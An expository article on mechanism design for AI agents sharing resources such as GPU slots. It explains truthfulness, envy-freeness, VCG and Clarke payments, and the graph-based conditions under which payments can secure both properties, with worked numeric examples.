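# Truthful and envy-free resource allocation among AI agents

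## What would it mean for an allocator to be truthful and envy-free?

An allocator, meaning a procedure for dividing resources, is truthful if no participant gains by misstating what the resources are worth to it. It is envy-free if no participant would rather have what another received, at the price the other paid. Truthfulness is a concept from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for participants who have private information and pursue their own ends. Envy-freeness is a concept from the study of fair division, and economists have used it as a test of fairness since the 1960s. Both properties are relevant to software now that AI agents share computing power, tools and tasks, because a program has to allocate them.

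In *Adaptive GPU Resource Allocation for Multi-Agent Collaborative Reasoning in Serverless Environments* (2025), an allocator divides graphics processor (GPU) capacity among a lightweight coordinating agent and three specialists, for language, vision and reasoning. It uses a score based on each agent's workload, minimum needs and priority, and takes no bids. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine something closer to a market, in which agents acting for different users bid for compute, datasets and high-priority execution slots. When agents serve different users, an agent may do better for its own user by overstating what it needs.

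### One slot, three agents

Suppose three agents want a single GPU slot. It is worth 10 to agent 1, 7 to agent 2 and 4 to agent 3, in money or internal credit. A program called the coordinator collects the agents' reports of these values and decides who gets the slot and what each agent pays. It has no other information about the values.

A bundle is whatever an agent receives, possibly nothing. Agent $i$'s valuation $v_i$ gives its value for each bundle. In the example, $v_1(\text{slot}) = 10$ and $v_1(\text{nothing}) = 0$. A profile $v$ is a list of valuations, one for each agent, and the true profile in the example is (10, 7, 4). An allocation rule $a$ turns each reported profile $v$ into a division of the resources in which agent $i$ receives bundle $a_i(v)$. A payment rule $p$ sets the amount $p_i(v)$ that agent $i$ pays. Together, the two rules form a mechanism.

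Agents have quasi-linear utility, which means the value of the bundle minus the payment:

$$u_i = v_i(a_i(v)) - p_i(v)$$

If agent 1 wins the slot and pays 7, its utility is 3. The formula assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to every agent, however much the agent already holds, and that no agent runs out of money. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan calls this assumption fairly reasonable in many circumstances.

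A negative payment is a subsidy from the coordinator to the agent. (Some papers instead count money received as positive.) Indivisible items are hard to share fairly without money. Goko, Igarashi and colleagues (2021), in *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy*, give the simplest case, one item and two agents who both want it. Without money, whichever agent doesn't get the item envies the other, so the only way to prevent envy is to give it to nobody. Subsidies need funding, however. Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments*, allow no outside money, so the agents' payments must sum to zero. They also require that no agent pay more than its budget.

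### The properties as inequalities

A mechanism is truthful if, for every agent $i$, every profile $v$ and every alternative report $v_i'$,

$$u_i \;\geq\; v_i(a_i(v')) - p_i(v')$$

where $v'$ is the profile in which agent $i$ reports $v_i'$ and everybody else reports as before. The left side is the agent's utility when it reports its true valuation, and the right side is its utility when it reports something else. Both sides use the true valuation $v_i$, since a false report changes what the agent gets but not what the agent wants. The inequality has to hold whatever the others report, so an agent needs no theory of its rivals in order to choose its report. Economists also call such a mechanism incentive compatible or strategy-proof.

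A mechanism is envy-free if, for every profile $v$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $j$,

$$u_i \;\geq\; v_i(a_j(v)) - p_j(v)$$

Agent $i$ envies agent $j$ exactly when this inequality fails, which anyone who has the valuations can check by arithmetic. The term does not imply that the agents have feelings.

The formulas look alike, but truthfulness compares one agent's outcomes across two profiles, while envy-freeness compares two agents' outcomes within one profile. *On the Interplay between Incentive Compatibility and Envy Freeness* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) rearranges each condition into an upper limit on agent $i$'s payment. For truthfulness, the limit depends on what the same agent would have paid after a different report. For envy-freeness, it depends on what another agent pays under the current reports, so payments can satisfy one condition and violate the other.

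Three other properties come up often. An allocation rule is efficient if it maximises the sum of the agents' valuations, $\sum_i v_i(a_i(v))$, which in the example means giving the slot to agent 1. A mechanism is individually rational if no truthful agent does worse by taking part than by staying out, so $u_i \geq 0$ when staying out is worth zero. It pays no subsidies if $p_i(v) \geq 0$ for every agent. In a companion paper, *Truth and Envy with Capacitated Valuations*, Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2010) look for mechanisms that have these three properties and are also truthful and envy-free.

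### Why a coordinator would want them

Truthfulness matters because an allocation can be no better than the reports it is based on. Nisan considers the two most obvious ways of charging for a single item, and both reward lying. If the coordinator gives the slot free to the agent with the highest report, every agent gains by exaggerating, and the slot may go to agent 3, who values it at 4, instead of agent 1, who values it at 10. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest winner gains nothing, since agent 1 would pay 10 for a slot worth 10. Each agent therefore bids below its true value and has to guess how far below it can safely go.

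People who share computing clusters have behaved this way. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, reports that a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee a certain level of utilisation, and that users ran loops that did nothing useful to raise their utilisation. It also reports that a cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of job, and that users who found one quota was low disguised those jobs as the other kind. The paper proposes a scheduler that uses no payments and under which users should not gain by lying about their demands. Its argument treats resources as divisible. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) shows that when the scheduler hands out whole tasks, a user can still gain by submitting a multiple of its true demand.

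Envy-freeness matters because envy gives an agent, or the person it works for, a specific complaint that the coordinator gave someone else a better deal, judged by the complainant's own preferences. Envy also gives the agent a motive to ask for a swap or, where new identities are easy to create, to return posing as the favoured agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of currency at the start, and they take their fairness standard from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An allocation passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another's resources and unspent currency to their own. If leftover currency keeps its value, the equal starting amounts cancel and the test becomes the inequality above.

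Envy-freeness is a weaker standard than equality. An outcome in which agent 1 keeps all the gain and the others get nothing can be envy-free if the price of the slot is high enough that the others would not want it.

A coordinator that cares only about envy still has reason to care about truthfulness, because it can check for envy only against the reports. Under the pay-your-bid rule, honest bids give an envy-free outcome, since agent 1 pays 10 and neither of the others wants the slot at that price. But if agent 1 expects weak competition and bids 6, while agent 2 bids 6.5 and agent 3 bids 3, agent 2 wins and pays 6.5. Agent 1 then envies agent 2, because it values the slot at 10 and would be 3.5 better off buying it at 6.5. The coordinator has no way of finding this out, because the reports show no envy.

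### VCG mechanisms and the Clarke payment

There is a general recipe for making truth the best report. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses an efficient allocation for the reported profile and charges each agent

$$p_i(v) = h_i(v_{-i}) - W_i(v)$$

Here $v_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' reports, and $W_i(v)$ for the total value they report for the bundles they receive. $h_i$ can be any function of $v_{-i}$ alone. The second term credits agent $i$ with the value that the other agents get from the allocation.

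Substituting the payment into the utility formula shows why this works. Agent $i$'s utility becomes its own value plus the others' reported value, minus $h_i$, which agent $i$ cannot influence. The coordinator picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, so if agent $i$ reports honestly, the coordinator maximises agent $i$'s utility, and a false report cannot increase it.

The choice of $h_i$ does not affect the incentives, but it determines who pays whom. The simplest option is to set it to zero. In the example, agent 1 then pays nothing, and agents 2 and 3 receive 10 each. The result is truthful and envy-free, and all three agents end up with a utility of 10, but the coordinator has spent 20 to give away a slot worth 10.

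The Clarke payment avoids this. It sets $h_i$ to the highest total value that the other agents could reach if agent $i$ were absent:

$$h_i(v_{-i}) = \max_{b} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b_j)$$

where $b$ ranges over all possible allocations. Agent $i$ then pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Without agent 1, the slot would go to agent 2 and the others would have a value of 7. With agent 1 present they have none, so agent 1 pays 7. Removing agent 2 or agent 3 changes nothing for anyone else, and they pay nothing. For a single item this is the second-price auction devised by the economist William Vickrey, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

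Nisan proves that when no agent places a negative value on any outcome, Clarke payments are individually rational and involve no subsidies. Cohen and colleagues add that, for the kinds of demand in their companion paper, no other efficient and truthful mechanism has both properties. This makes the Clarke payment the natural default, and designers of markets for AI agents have adopted it. For instance, *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) relies on VCG payments for truthful bidding.

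### Three ways to charge for the slot

Cohen and colleagues illustrate how the two properties come apart with three payment rules for a single item. All three give the item to the agent with the highest report, so they differ only in the money. On the values 10, 7 and 4 they work out like this:

| Rule | Payments by agents 1, 2, 3 | Utilities | Truthful? | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rebates | 4, −6, −3 | 6, 6, 3 | Yes | No |
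| Compensation for losers | 0, −7, −7 | 10, 7, 7 | No | Yes |
| Second price | 7, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |

The rule with unequal rebates is a VCG mechanism in which $h_i$ is the lowest report among the other agents, so $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 4$ and $h_3 = 7$. Each agent's utility is the total value of 10 minus its $h_i$, which gives 6, 6 and 3, and no agent can do better by lying. But agent 3 envies agent 2, because neither gets the slot and agent 2 receives 6 while agent 3 receives only 3. To prevent envy, two agents with the same bundle must pay or receive the same amount, since otherwise the one with the worse terms will envy the other.

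Under compensation for losers, the winner pays nothing and each loser receives the second-highest report, which is 7. Agent 1 prefers the slot, agent 3 prefers the cash, and agent 2 is indifferent between 7 in cash and a free slot worth 7, so no agent envies another. But agent 2's own report sets the compensation. If it reports 9, agent 1 still wins and agent 2 collects 9. Agent 3 could overreport in the same way. Overreporting is also risky for agents that do not know the top value. If agent 2 reports 11, it wins a slot worth only 7 to it, and the total value drops from 10 to 7.

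The second-price rule has both properties. Agent 1 wins with any report above 7 and pays 7 regardless, so exaggerating gains it nothing and dropping below 7 costs it a profit of 3. Agent 2 could win only by reporting more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for something worth 7. Envy is absent too, since at a price of 7 agent 2 is indifferent to the slot and agent 3 does not want it. (Whether language models see this when they bid is an empirical matter, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) sets out a test with three bidders and a second-price rule.)

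Given the true valuations, a single outcome is enough to check for envy but not for truthfulness, which depends on how payments would change if the reports were different. The payments of 0, −7 and −7 in the table, for example, could also come from a truthful mechanism. Suppose the coordinator promises every agent a flat 7 before anyone reports, and then runs a second-price auction. The payments on this profile are again 0, −7 and −7, but if agent 2 now reports 9, it still collects 7, and only agent 1's payment changes.

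### Why one slot is the easy case

With one slot, a single number describes each agent's valuation, and an agent either gets the slot or gets nothing. For the payments to be envy-free, both losers must pay the same amount, and the winner must pay between 7 and 10 more than they do. If the difference were less than 7, agent 2 would envy the winner, and if it were more than 10, agent 1 would envy the losers. The second-price rule is truthful and sets the difference at exactly 7, the bottom of that range, so it is also envy-free.

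An efficient mechanism can still be both truthful and envy-free when there are several different items and each agent can take only one. This can fail when some agents can use more items than others. Cohen and colleagues prove that no efficient mechanism for that kind of demand has both properties unless the coordinator is willing to pay subsidies.

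## Which allocation rules can be made truthful, and which envy-free, taken separately?

Operators often choose how a system divides its resources before they think about payments. Suppose a coordinator already gives GPU time to the agents that report the most urgent jobs. Charges that make honest reporting each agent's best policy may or may not exist. Two theorems, one for truthfulness and one for envy-freeness, show how to tell from the allocation rule alone whether suitable payments exist. In both, the rule limits the differences between payments, and suitable payments exist exactly when these limits can all be met at once.

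### Cyclic monotonicity

Pick one agent and hold everyone else's report constant. The agent's bundle and payment now depend only on its own report. List some of its possible valuations as $v^1, \dots, v^K$, and write $x^k$ for the bundle it receives and $p^k$ for the amount it pays when it reports $v^k$. If $v^k$ is its true valuation and $v^{k+1}$ a possible lie, the truthfulness inequality, with the payments moved to one side, becomes

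$$v^k(x^k) - v^k(x^{k+1}) \;\geq\; p^k - p^{k+1}$$

The left side is how much more the agent values its own bundle than the one it would get by lying. It depends on the allocation rule and not on the payments. Now let $v^1$ follow $v^K$, so that the list closes into a cycle, and add up the $K$ inequalities. Each payment appears on the right once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right side comes to zero whatever the payments are. What remains is a condition on the allocation rule:

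$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ v^k(x^k) - v^k(x^{k+1}) \right] \;\geq\; 0, \qquad x^{K+1} = x^1$$

An allocation rule is cyclically monotone if this holds for every agent, every combination of the others' reports and every finite cycle of the agent's own possible valuations. The addition above proves that a rule without this property has no truthful payments. Jean-Charles Rochet proved the converse, that every cyclically monotone rule has truthful payments, in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987).

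The converse takes more work, because someone has to produce the payments. One way is to treat them as distances. Draw a point for each valuation the agent might report, and draw an arrow from every point $v^j$ to every other point $v^k$, with length

$$v^k(x^k) - v^k(x^j)$$

Some lengths may be negative. Truthfulness means that $p^k$ is never more than $p^j$ plus the length of the arrow from $v^j$ to $v^k$. Suppose we pick any point as the start and set each report's payment to the length of the shortest route from the start to that report. The shortest route to $v^k$ cannot be longer than the shortest route to $v^j$ followed by the arrow from $v^j$ to $v^k$, so these payments satisfy every truthfulness inequality.

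The construction fails only if some cycle of arrows has a negative total length. A route could then get shorter each time it went round the cycle, so there would be no shortest route. But the sum in Rochet's condition is the total length of a cycle, and under cyclic monotonicity it is never negative.

If an agent has infinitely many possible valuations, there may be no shortest route. The coordinator can then charge the lower limit of the route lengths. This limit exists because any route plus the arrow back to the start forms a cycle.

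This construction yields the second-price rule. Suppose the highest rival report for a single slot is 7, and agent 1 gets the slot if it reports more than 7. A report of 0 wins nothing, so the arrow from 0 to 10 has length 10, which is the slot's value to an agent with a value of 10. The route through a report of 7.01 is shorter. Its first arrow, from 0 to 7.01, has length 7.01, and its second, from 7.01 to 10, has length 0 because both reports win the same slot. As the intermediate report approaches 7 from above, the length of the route approaches 7, so the distance from 0 to 10 is 7, the second price.

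If two reports bring an agent the same bundle, the arrows between them have length 0 in both directions, so the agent must pay the same for either report. A truthful payment rule therefore amounts to a price list for bundles that can depend on the other agents' reports but not on the agent's own. The coordinator can also add a flat amount to every price, as long as that amount depends only on the others' reports. In a VCG mechanism, the function $h_i$ sets this amount.

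Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, says that the theorem's only assumption about preferences is quasi-linearity. The theorem extends a result about convex functions by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) extends the shortest-path proof to agents whose values depend partly on what other agents know. In that setting, reporting honestly is an agent's best choice only if the others are honest too.

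### When it is enough to compare two reports

A rule can have a great many cycles to check. The shortest ones contain two reports, $v$ and $v'$, which bring the bundles $x$ and $x'$. For these the condition becomes

$$v(x) - v(x') \;\geq\; v'(x) - v'(x')$$

Weak monotonicity is a condition on each pair of reports. If changing the report from $v'$ to $v$ changes the bundle from $x'$ to $x$, then that change must be worth at least as much under $v$ as under $v'$. When a single number describes each valuation, as with one slot, this means only that an agent never gets less by reporting a higher value. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that, in this case, checking pairs is enough to establish that a rule can be made truthful.

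With several kinds of bundle, checking pairs may not be enough. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, give an example with three outcomes and an agent that has three possible valuations. The outcomes can stand for no machine, a small machine and a large machine:

| Valuation | No machine | Small machine | Large machine | The rule assigns |
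|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v^1$ | 0 | 55 | 70 | No machine |
| $v^2$ | 0 | 60 | 85 | Small machine |
| $v^3$ | 0 | 40 | 75 | Large machine |

Every pair passes, because the valuation that gets the better machine always values the improvement more. Moving from no machine to a small one is worth 60 under $v^2$ and 55 under $v^1$. Moving from a small machine to a large one is worth 35 under $v^3$ and 25 under $v^2$. Moving from no machine to a large one is worth 75 under $v^3$ and 70 under $v^1$.

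Yet no payments make the rule truthful. Let the charge for no machine be zero. The small machine must then cost at least 55, or an agent with valuation $v^1$ would report $v^2$ to get it. The large machine must cost at least 25 more than the small one, or an agent with valuation $v^2$ would report $v^3$. The large machine must therefore cost at least 80, but an agent with valuation $v^3$ values it at only 75, so it would report $v^1$ and take nothing. The sum round the cycle is −55 − 25 + 75 = −5, which violates cyclic monotonicity.

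The example depends on the agent having so few possible valuations. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak monotonicity is sufficient for rules with finitely many outcomes and no lotteries if the agent could have any non-negative valuation that respects a given ranking of outcomes, such as the ranking in which extra items never hurt. Michael Saks and Lan Yu later extended the result to every convex set of valuations, meaning a set that contains all weighted averages of its members.

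Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, show that convexity is almost necessary for pairwise checks to guarantee truthful payments exist. If describing the possible valuations takes more than one number, and the set of valuations is not convex even with its boundary added, then some rule passes every pairwise check but no payments make it truthful. The rules in their proof may use lotteries whose probabilities add up to less than one. They point out that gross substitutes, a well-known class of valuations, is not convex. An agent in that class never gives up an item because a different item became more expensive.

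The checks a coordinator needs therefore depend on how varied the agents can be. If agents can have any values at all for the bundles on offer, pairwise checks are enough for a rule without lotteries. If they come in a few standard types, each with fixed values, the coordinator also needs to check the longer cycles, though there are not many of these when there are only a few types.

### Local efficiency

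The same addition works for envy. Take one profile, and let agent $i$ receive bundle $a_i$ and pay $p_i$. Agent $i$ does not envy agent $j$ if

$$v_i(a_i) - v_i(a_j) \;\geq\; p_i - p_j$$

Now consider any reshuffle $\pi$ of the bundles, in which agent $i$ would receive the bundle that currently belongs to agent $\pi(i)$. Put $j = \pi(i)$ and add up the inequalities for all the agents. The payments cancel again, because each bundle has one owner before the reshuffle and one after it. This leaves

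$$\sum_i v_i(a_i) \;\geq\; \sum_i v_i(a_{\pi(i)})$$

An allocation rule is locally efficient if, at every profile, no redistribution of the existing bundles among the agents raises total value. Haake, Raith and Su (2002), in *Bidding for envy-freeness*, showed that envy-free payments exist exactly when the rule is locally efficient. They also gave a procedure for finding these payments, which compensates envious agents in a set order and is simple enough to carry out by hand.

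An example with two agents and two tools shows why the condition is necessary. Agent 1 values tool a at 5 and tool b at 2, while agent 2 values tool a at 4 and tool b at 3. Suppose agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a. Agent 1 would gain 3 by switching to a, so it will envy agent 2 unless agent 2 pays at least 3 more. But agent 2 would lose only 1 by switching to b, so it will envy agent 1 if it pays more than 1 extra. No payments can therefore make this allocation envy-free. If the agents swap tools, the allocation is envy-free as long as agent 1 pays between 1 and 3 more than agent 2.

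Halpern and Shah, in *Fair Division with Subsidy*, put the theorem in the form that most recent papers use. In their envy graph each agent is a point, and the arrow from agent $i$ to agent $j$ has weight

$$w(i,j) = v_i(a_j) - v_i(a_i)$$

The weight from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is how much more $i$ values $j$'s bundle than its own, ignoring payments, so it is negative if $i$ prefers its own. If each agent in a cycle took the next agent's bundle, total value would change by the sum of the weights in the cycle. Every reshuffle of the bundles consists of such cycles, so an allocation is locally efficient exactly when no cycle has positive weight.

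When no cycle does, it is enough to pay each agent the weight of the heaviest route that starts from it. This is the shortest-path construction with the signs reversed, since Halpern and Shah count money received instead of money paid. To see it at work, add a third agent and a third tool to the example and let each agent have one tool:

| | Tool a | Tool b | Tool c | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
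| Agent 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | a |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | b |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | c |

This assignment has a total value of 9, and no other assignment of one tool per agent gives more than 7. Agent 1 envies no one, so it receives no payment. Agent 2 values tool a at 1 more than its own tool b, so it receives 1. Agent 3 values tool b at 1 more than its own tool c, but a payment of 1 would not remove its envy, because agent 2 also receives 1. Agent 3 therefore needs 2, the weight of the route from agent 3 through agent 2 to agent 1.

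Halpern and Shah prove that, for a given allocation, no set of envy-free subsidies pays any agent less than this. A coordinator that does not want to pay anyone can charge each of the three agents 2 more, so that they pay 2, 1 and 0. Comparisons between agents do not change, because every payment rises by the same amount.

The proof uses only each agent's value for each bundle, so it holds however the values of single items combine. *Discrepancy And Fair Division For Non-Additive Valuations* (Dupre la Tour and Fujii, 2025) relies on this when a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (2026) applies the same characterisation when some items are burdens.

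*Envy-Free Chore Allocation with Unit Subsidies under Negative Dichotomous Valuations* (2026) notes that a coordinator whose allocation fails the test can keep the bundles, whatever they are, and reassign them to maximise total value, which is a standard matching problem. The new allocation is locally efficient by construction.

### Wasteful divisions can pass

Local efficiency is much weaker than efficiency. It compares only different ways of assigning the bundles the coordinator has already formed, so an allocation can be locally efficient even if those bundles were badly chosen.

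In the earlier example with two agents and two tools, if having both tools is worth the sum of their separate values, each agent values the pair at 7. Giving both tools to agent 1 yields a total value of 7, although the total would be 8 if each agent had the right tool. The division is still locally efficient, because swapping the two agents' bundles leaves the total at 7, and it is envy-free if agent 1 pays exactly 7 more than agent 2. Throwing both tools away would also be locally efficient.

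This slack can be useful. *Online Fair Division With Subsidy* (Kulkarni, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studies items that arrive one at a time and that the coordinator must assign immediately and permanently. Suppose two agents can each use only one slot. The first slot is worth 5 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, and the coordinator gives it to agent 1. Then a second slot arrives that is worth 5 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. Giving the first slot to agent 2 and the second to agent 1 would have produced a total value of 9, but the coordinator can no longer reassign the first slot.

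If the coordinator gives the second slot to agent 2, the allocation is not locally efficient, because a swap would raise the total from 5 to 9. If it gives the second slot to agent 1, who has no use for it, the total is still 5, but the only possible swap would give both slots to agent 2, who values them at 4. The allocation is therefore locally efficient, and envy-free payments exist.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that a coordinator can always preserve local efficiency in this way when each agent can use only a limited number of items, but not always when agents have diminishing returns in general. An operator can therefore infer little from a guarantee of envy-freeness about how much value an allocator produces, and has to check that separately if output matters.

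### Neither condition implies the other

Rochet observes that if the different valuations in the theorem belong to different agents, the theorem characterises envy-free allocations. The same mathematics applies to one agent's possible reports for truthfulness and to all the agents' actual reports for envy-freeness.

The list to check for envy-freeness is short, so a coordinator can quickly tell whether envy-free payments exist at a given profile. Halpern and Shah show that once the agents' values for the bundles are known, the number of steps in this check grows roughly with the cube of the number of agents. The list for truthfulness may be too long to write out, in which case the designer needs a general proof that the rule is cyclically monotone.

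The bundles on the two lists also differ in whether they can overlap. Bundles at one profile can't, because only one agent can have a given slot, but a single agent might win the same slot under many different reports.

Because the lists differ, a rule can pass one test and fail the other. Cohen and colleagues give an example in each direction. If a coordinator gives the only item to agent 1 whatever anyone reports, and charges nothing, no agent can gain by lying. But if agent 1 values the item at 4 and agent 2 values it at 10, the allocation is not locally efficient, and no payments can make it envy-free. Agent 1 would have to pay at least 10 more than agent 2 to stop agent 2's envy, but would envy agent 2 if the difference exceeded 4.

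For the reverse, Cohen and colleagues divide a single resource, such as an hour of GPU time, between two agents. Agent 1 values the whole of it at $z_1$ and agent 2 at $z_2$, and each values a share in proportion. If the values are equal, each agent gets half. If $z_1$ is less than $z_2$, agent 1's share is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{z_1}{2(z_1+z_2)}$$

and agent 2 gets the rest. If $z_1$ is greater, the agents swap roles. The agent with the higher value always gets the larger share, so exchanging the shares would lower total value. The rule is therefore locally efficient and has envy-free payments at every profile.

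No payments make this rule truthful, because the agent with the lower value gets a smaller share as its value rises. When agent 2's value is 3, agent 1 gets a share of 0.125 if it reports 1 and 0.05 if it reports 2. If agent 1's true value is 1, the larger share is worth 0.075 more to it, so reporting 1 can cost at most 0.075 more than reporting 2, or the agent would report 2. If its true value is 2, the larger share is worth 0.15 more, so reporting 1 must cost at least 0.15 more, or the agent would report 1. No payments meet both requirements. This contradiction involves only two reports, so the rule fails even weak monotonicity.

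Both examples are artificial, and the first treats the agents unequally by design. Under stronger conditions, incentives do rule out envy. Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, considers mechanisms with three properties. First, no single agent can gain by misreporting, and no two agents can both gain by misreporting together. Second, if agents exchange valuations, they also exchange utilities. Third, utilities change continuously as valuations change. When the set of possible valuations is rich enough, every such mechanism is envy-free, and so its allocations are locally efficient. The rule that always favours agent 1 lacks the second property. Tierney shows that the result needs the first two properties but leaves open whether it needs continuity.

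An efficient rule passes both tests. It is cyclically monotone because VCG payments make it truthful, and an allocation that maximises total value over all divisions also maximises it over reshuffles of its own bundles. Any rule that passes both tests has truthful payments and envy-free payments, but there may be no payments that are both truthful and envy-free.

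## When can a single set of payments secure both?

Truthfulness and envy-freeness each limit the differences between payments through linear inequalities. In *Lower Bound for Envy-Free and Truthful Makespan Approximation on Related Machines* (2011), a coordinator divides work among machines of different speeds. For a given allocation rule, the envy-free payments form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. The usual formula for envy-free payments gives a point in this region that is not truthful, but other points might be. The truthful payments also form a flat-sided region, and a single set of payments can secure both properties if the two regions overlap. Cohen and colleagues found an exact test for this overlap by representing both sets of inequalities in one graph.

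### One graph for both properties

The graph has a vertex $(i, v)$ for every agent $i$ and every profile $v$. Each vertex has one unknown, the payment $p_i(v)$. Weighted arrows, called arcs, connect the vertices. An arc of weight $w$ from one vertex to another means that the payment at the second can exceed the payment at the first by at most $w$.

Envy arcs connect different agents at the same profile. The arc from $(j, v)$ to $(i, v)$ has weight

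$$v_i(a_i(v)) - v_i(a_j(v))$$

so agent $i$ can pay more than agent $j$ only up to the extra value that agent $i$ sees in its own bundle. These are the arrows of Halpern and Shah's envy graph with their directions and signs reversed, so the cycles that cause trouble are now negative instead of positive.

Truthfulness arcs connect different reports by the same agent, with everybody else's reports held constant. If $v$ and $v'$ differ only in agent $i$'s report, the arc from $(i, v')$ to $(i, v)$ has weight

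$$v_i(a_i(v)) - v_i(a_i(v'))$$

In both formulas, the valuation is the one that belongs to the vertex where the arc ends.

With only the envy arcs, the graph splits into separate clusters, one for each profile. The rule is locally efficient exactly when none of these clusters contains a negative cycle. With only the truthfulness arcs, there is one cluster for each agent and each combination of the other agents' reports, and the rule is cyclically monotone exactly when none of these clusters contains a negative cycle. Every vertex belongs to one cluster of each kind, so including all the arcs connects the clusters and creates cycles that use both kinds of arcs, which neither condition covers.

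To see what the weights mean, suppose a GPU slot is worth 7 to agent 2 and either 10 or 5 to agent 1, and the coordinator gives it to the agent who values it more. There are then two profiles, (10, 7) and (5, 7), and four vertices.

| From | To | Kind of arc | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 at (10, 7) | Agent 1 at (10, 7) | Envy | 10 |
| Agent 1 at (10, 7) | Agent 2 at (10, 7) | Envy | −7 |
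| Agent 1 at (5, 7) | Agent 2 at (5, 7) | Envy | 7 |
| Agent 2 at (5, 7) | Agent 1 at (5, 7) | Envy | −5 |
| Agent 1 at (5, 7) | Agent 1 at (10, 7) | Truthfulness | 10 |
| Agent 1 at (10, 7) | Agent 1 at (5, 7) | Truthfulness | −5 |

At (10, 7), agent 1 wins the slot. The weight of 10 means agent 1 can pay at most 10 more than agent 2, and the weight of −7 means agent 2 must pay at least 7 less than agent 1. The graph has only three cycles, each a pair of opposite arcs, whose weights total 3, 2 and 5.

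### The theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues prove that an allocation rule has payments that are both truthful and envy-free if and only if the combined graph has no cycle with negative total weight.

To prove one direction, suppose payments with both properties exist. Let $p(x)$ be the payment at vertex $x$ and $w(x, y)$ the weight of the arc from $x$ to $y$. Every arc gives an inequality $p(y) - p(x) \leq w(x, y)$. As before, the payments cancel when we add these inequalities around a cycle, so the cycle's total weight cannot be negative, whatever mixture of arcs it contains.

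Conversely, suppose no cycle is negative. Pick any starting vertex, and let the payment at each vertex be the length of the shortest route to it, as in the proof of Rochet's theorem. These payments respect the limit set by every arc. Each truthfulness and no-envy inequality has its own arc, so the payments satisfy them all.

In the example with one slot, the shortest routes starting from agent 1 at (5, 7) have length 0 to itself, 7 to agent 2 at (5, 7), 10 to agent 1 at (10, 7), and 10 − 7 = 3 to agent 2 at (10, 7). Charging these amounts is truthful and envy-free. But at (10, 7) agent 2 pays 3 and receives nothing, so it would have done better to stay out. Second-price payments also satisfy all six limits, and they avoid this problem by charging nothing to the agent that doesn't get the slot. Agent 1 pays 7 for the slot at (10, 7), and agent 2 pays 5 for it at (5, 7).

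The theorem therefore guarantees neither individual rationality nor the absence of subsidies. Subtracting the same amount from every payment leaves the differences between payments unchanged, so if there are finitely many profiles, the coordinator can always lower all payments until no agent loses by taking part. In the example, it would have to lower them by 3, and at (5, 7) it would then pay a subsidy of 3 to agent 1, who receives nothing in the allocation.

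*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2007) shows how to determine how much choice of payments remains. The paper studies only truthfulness, but its result applies to graphs in general, including this one. In a graph without negative cycles in which every vertex can be reached from every other, the payment at $y$ can exceed the payment at $x$ by at most the distance from $x$ to $y$, and must exceed it by at least minus the distance from $y$ back to $x$. If the two distances add up to zero for every pair of vertices, the payments are unique except for a constant added to all of them. In the example, the distance from agent 1 at (5, 7) to agent 1 at (10, 7) is 10 and the distance back is −5, so the charge for winning can be anything from 5 to 10 more than the charge for losing.

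### Why the payments stay finite

If an agent's value can be any number in some range, the graph has infinitely many vertices. As with truthfulness alone, the coordinator can charge the greatest lower bound on the lengths of the routes to a vertex. That bound would not exist if the lengths could decrease without bound.

The combined graph rules this out because every vertex can be reached from every other. A path from $(i, v)$ to $(j, v')$ changes the reports one agent at a time. A truthfulness arc replaces agent $i$'s report in $v$ with its report in $v'$. An envy arc then leads to another agent at the new profile, and a truthfulness arc replaces that agent's report. Once every report has been replaced, one more envy arc leads to agent $j$ if needed. With $n$ agents, the path has at most $2n$ arcs. This argument requires only that every combination of the agents' possible valuations is a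 possible profile.

For any vertex $y$, let $R$ be the length of a fixed route from $y$ back to the start. Any route from the start to $y$, followed by this return route, is made up of cycles, so the outward route has length at least $-R$ and the lower limit is finite. The inequality $p(y) \leq p(x) + w(x, y)$ still holds for these limits, because any route to $x$ can be extended by the arc to $y$. Heydenreich and colleagues use this argument for infinite graphs, and it fills a small gap in the proof by Cohen and colleagues, which refers only to shortest paths.

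The argument would fail without the return routes. For example, suppose a graph has a start $s$, an end $t$ and infinitely many vertices between them, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An arc of weight $-k$ leads from $s$ to vertex $k$, and an arc of weight 0 leads from vertex $k$ to $t$. The graph has no cycles, so it has no negative cycles. But the payment at $t$ would have to be at least $k$ below the payment at $s$ for every whole number $k$, which is impossible.

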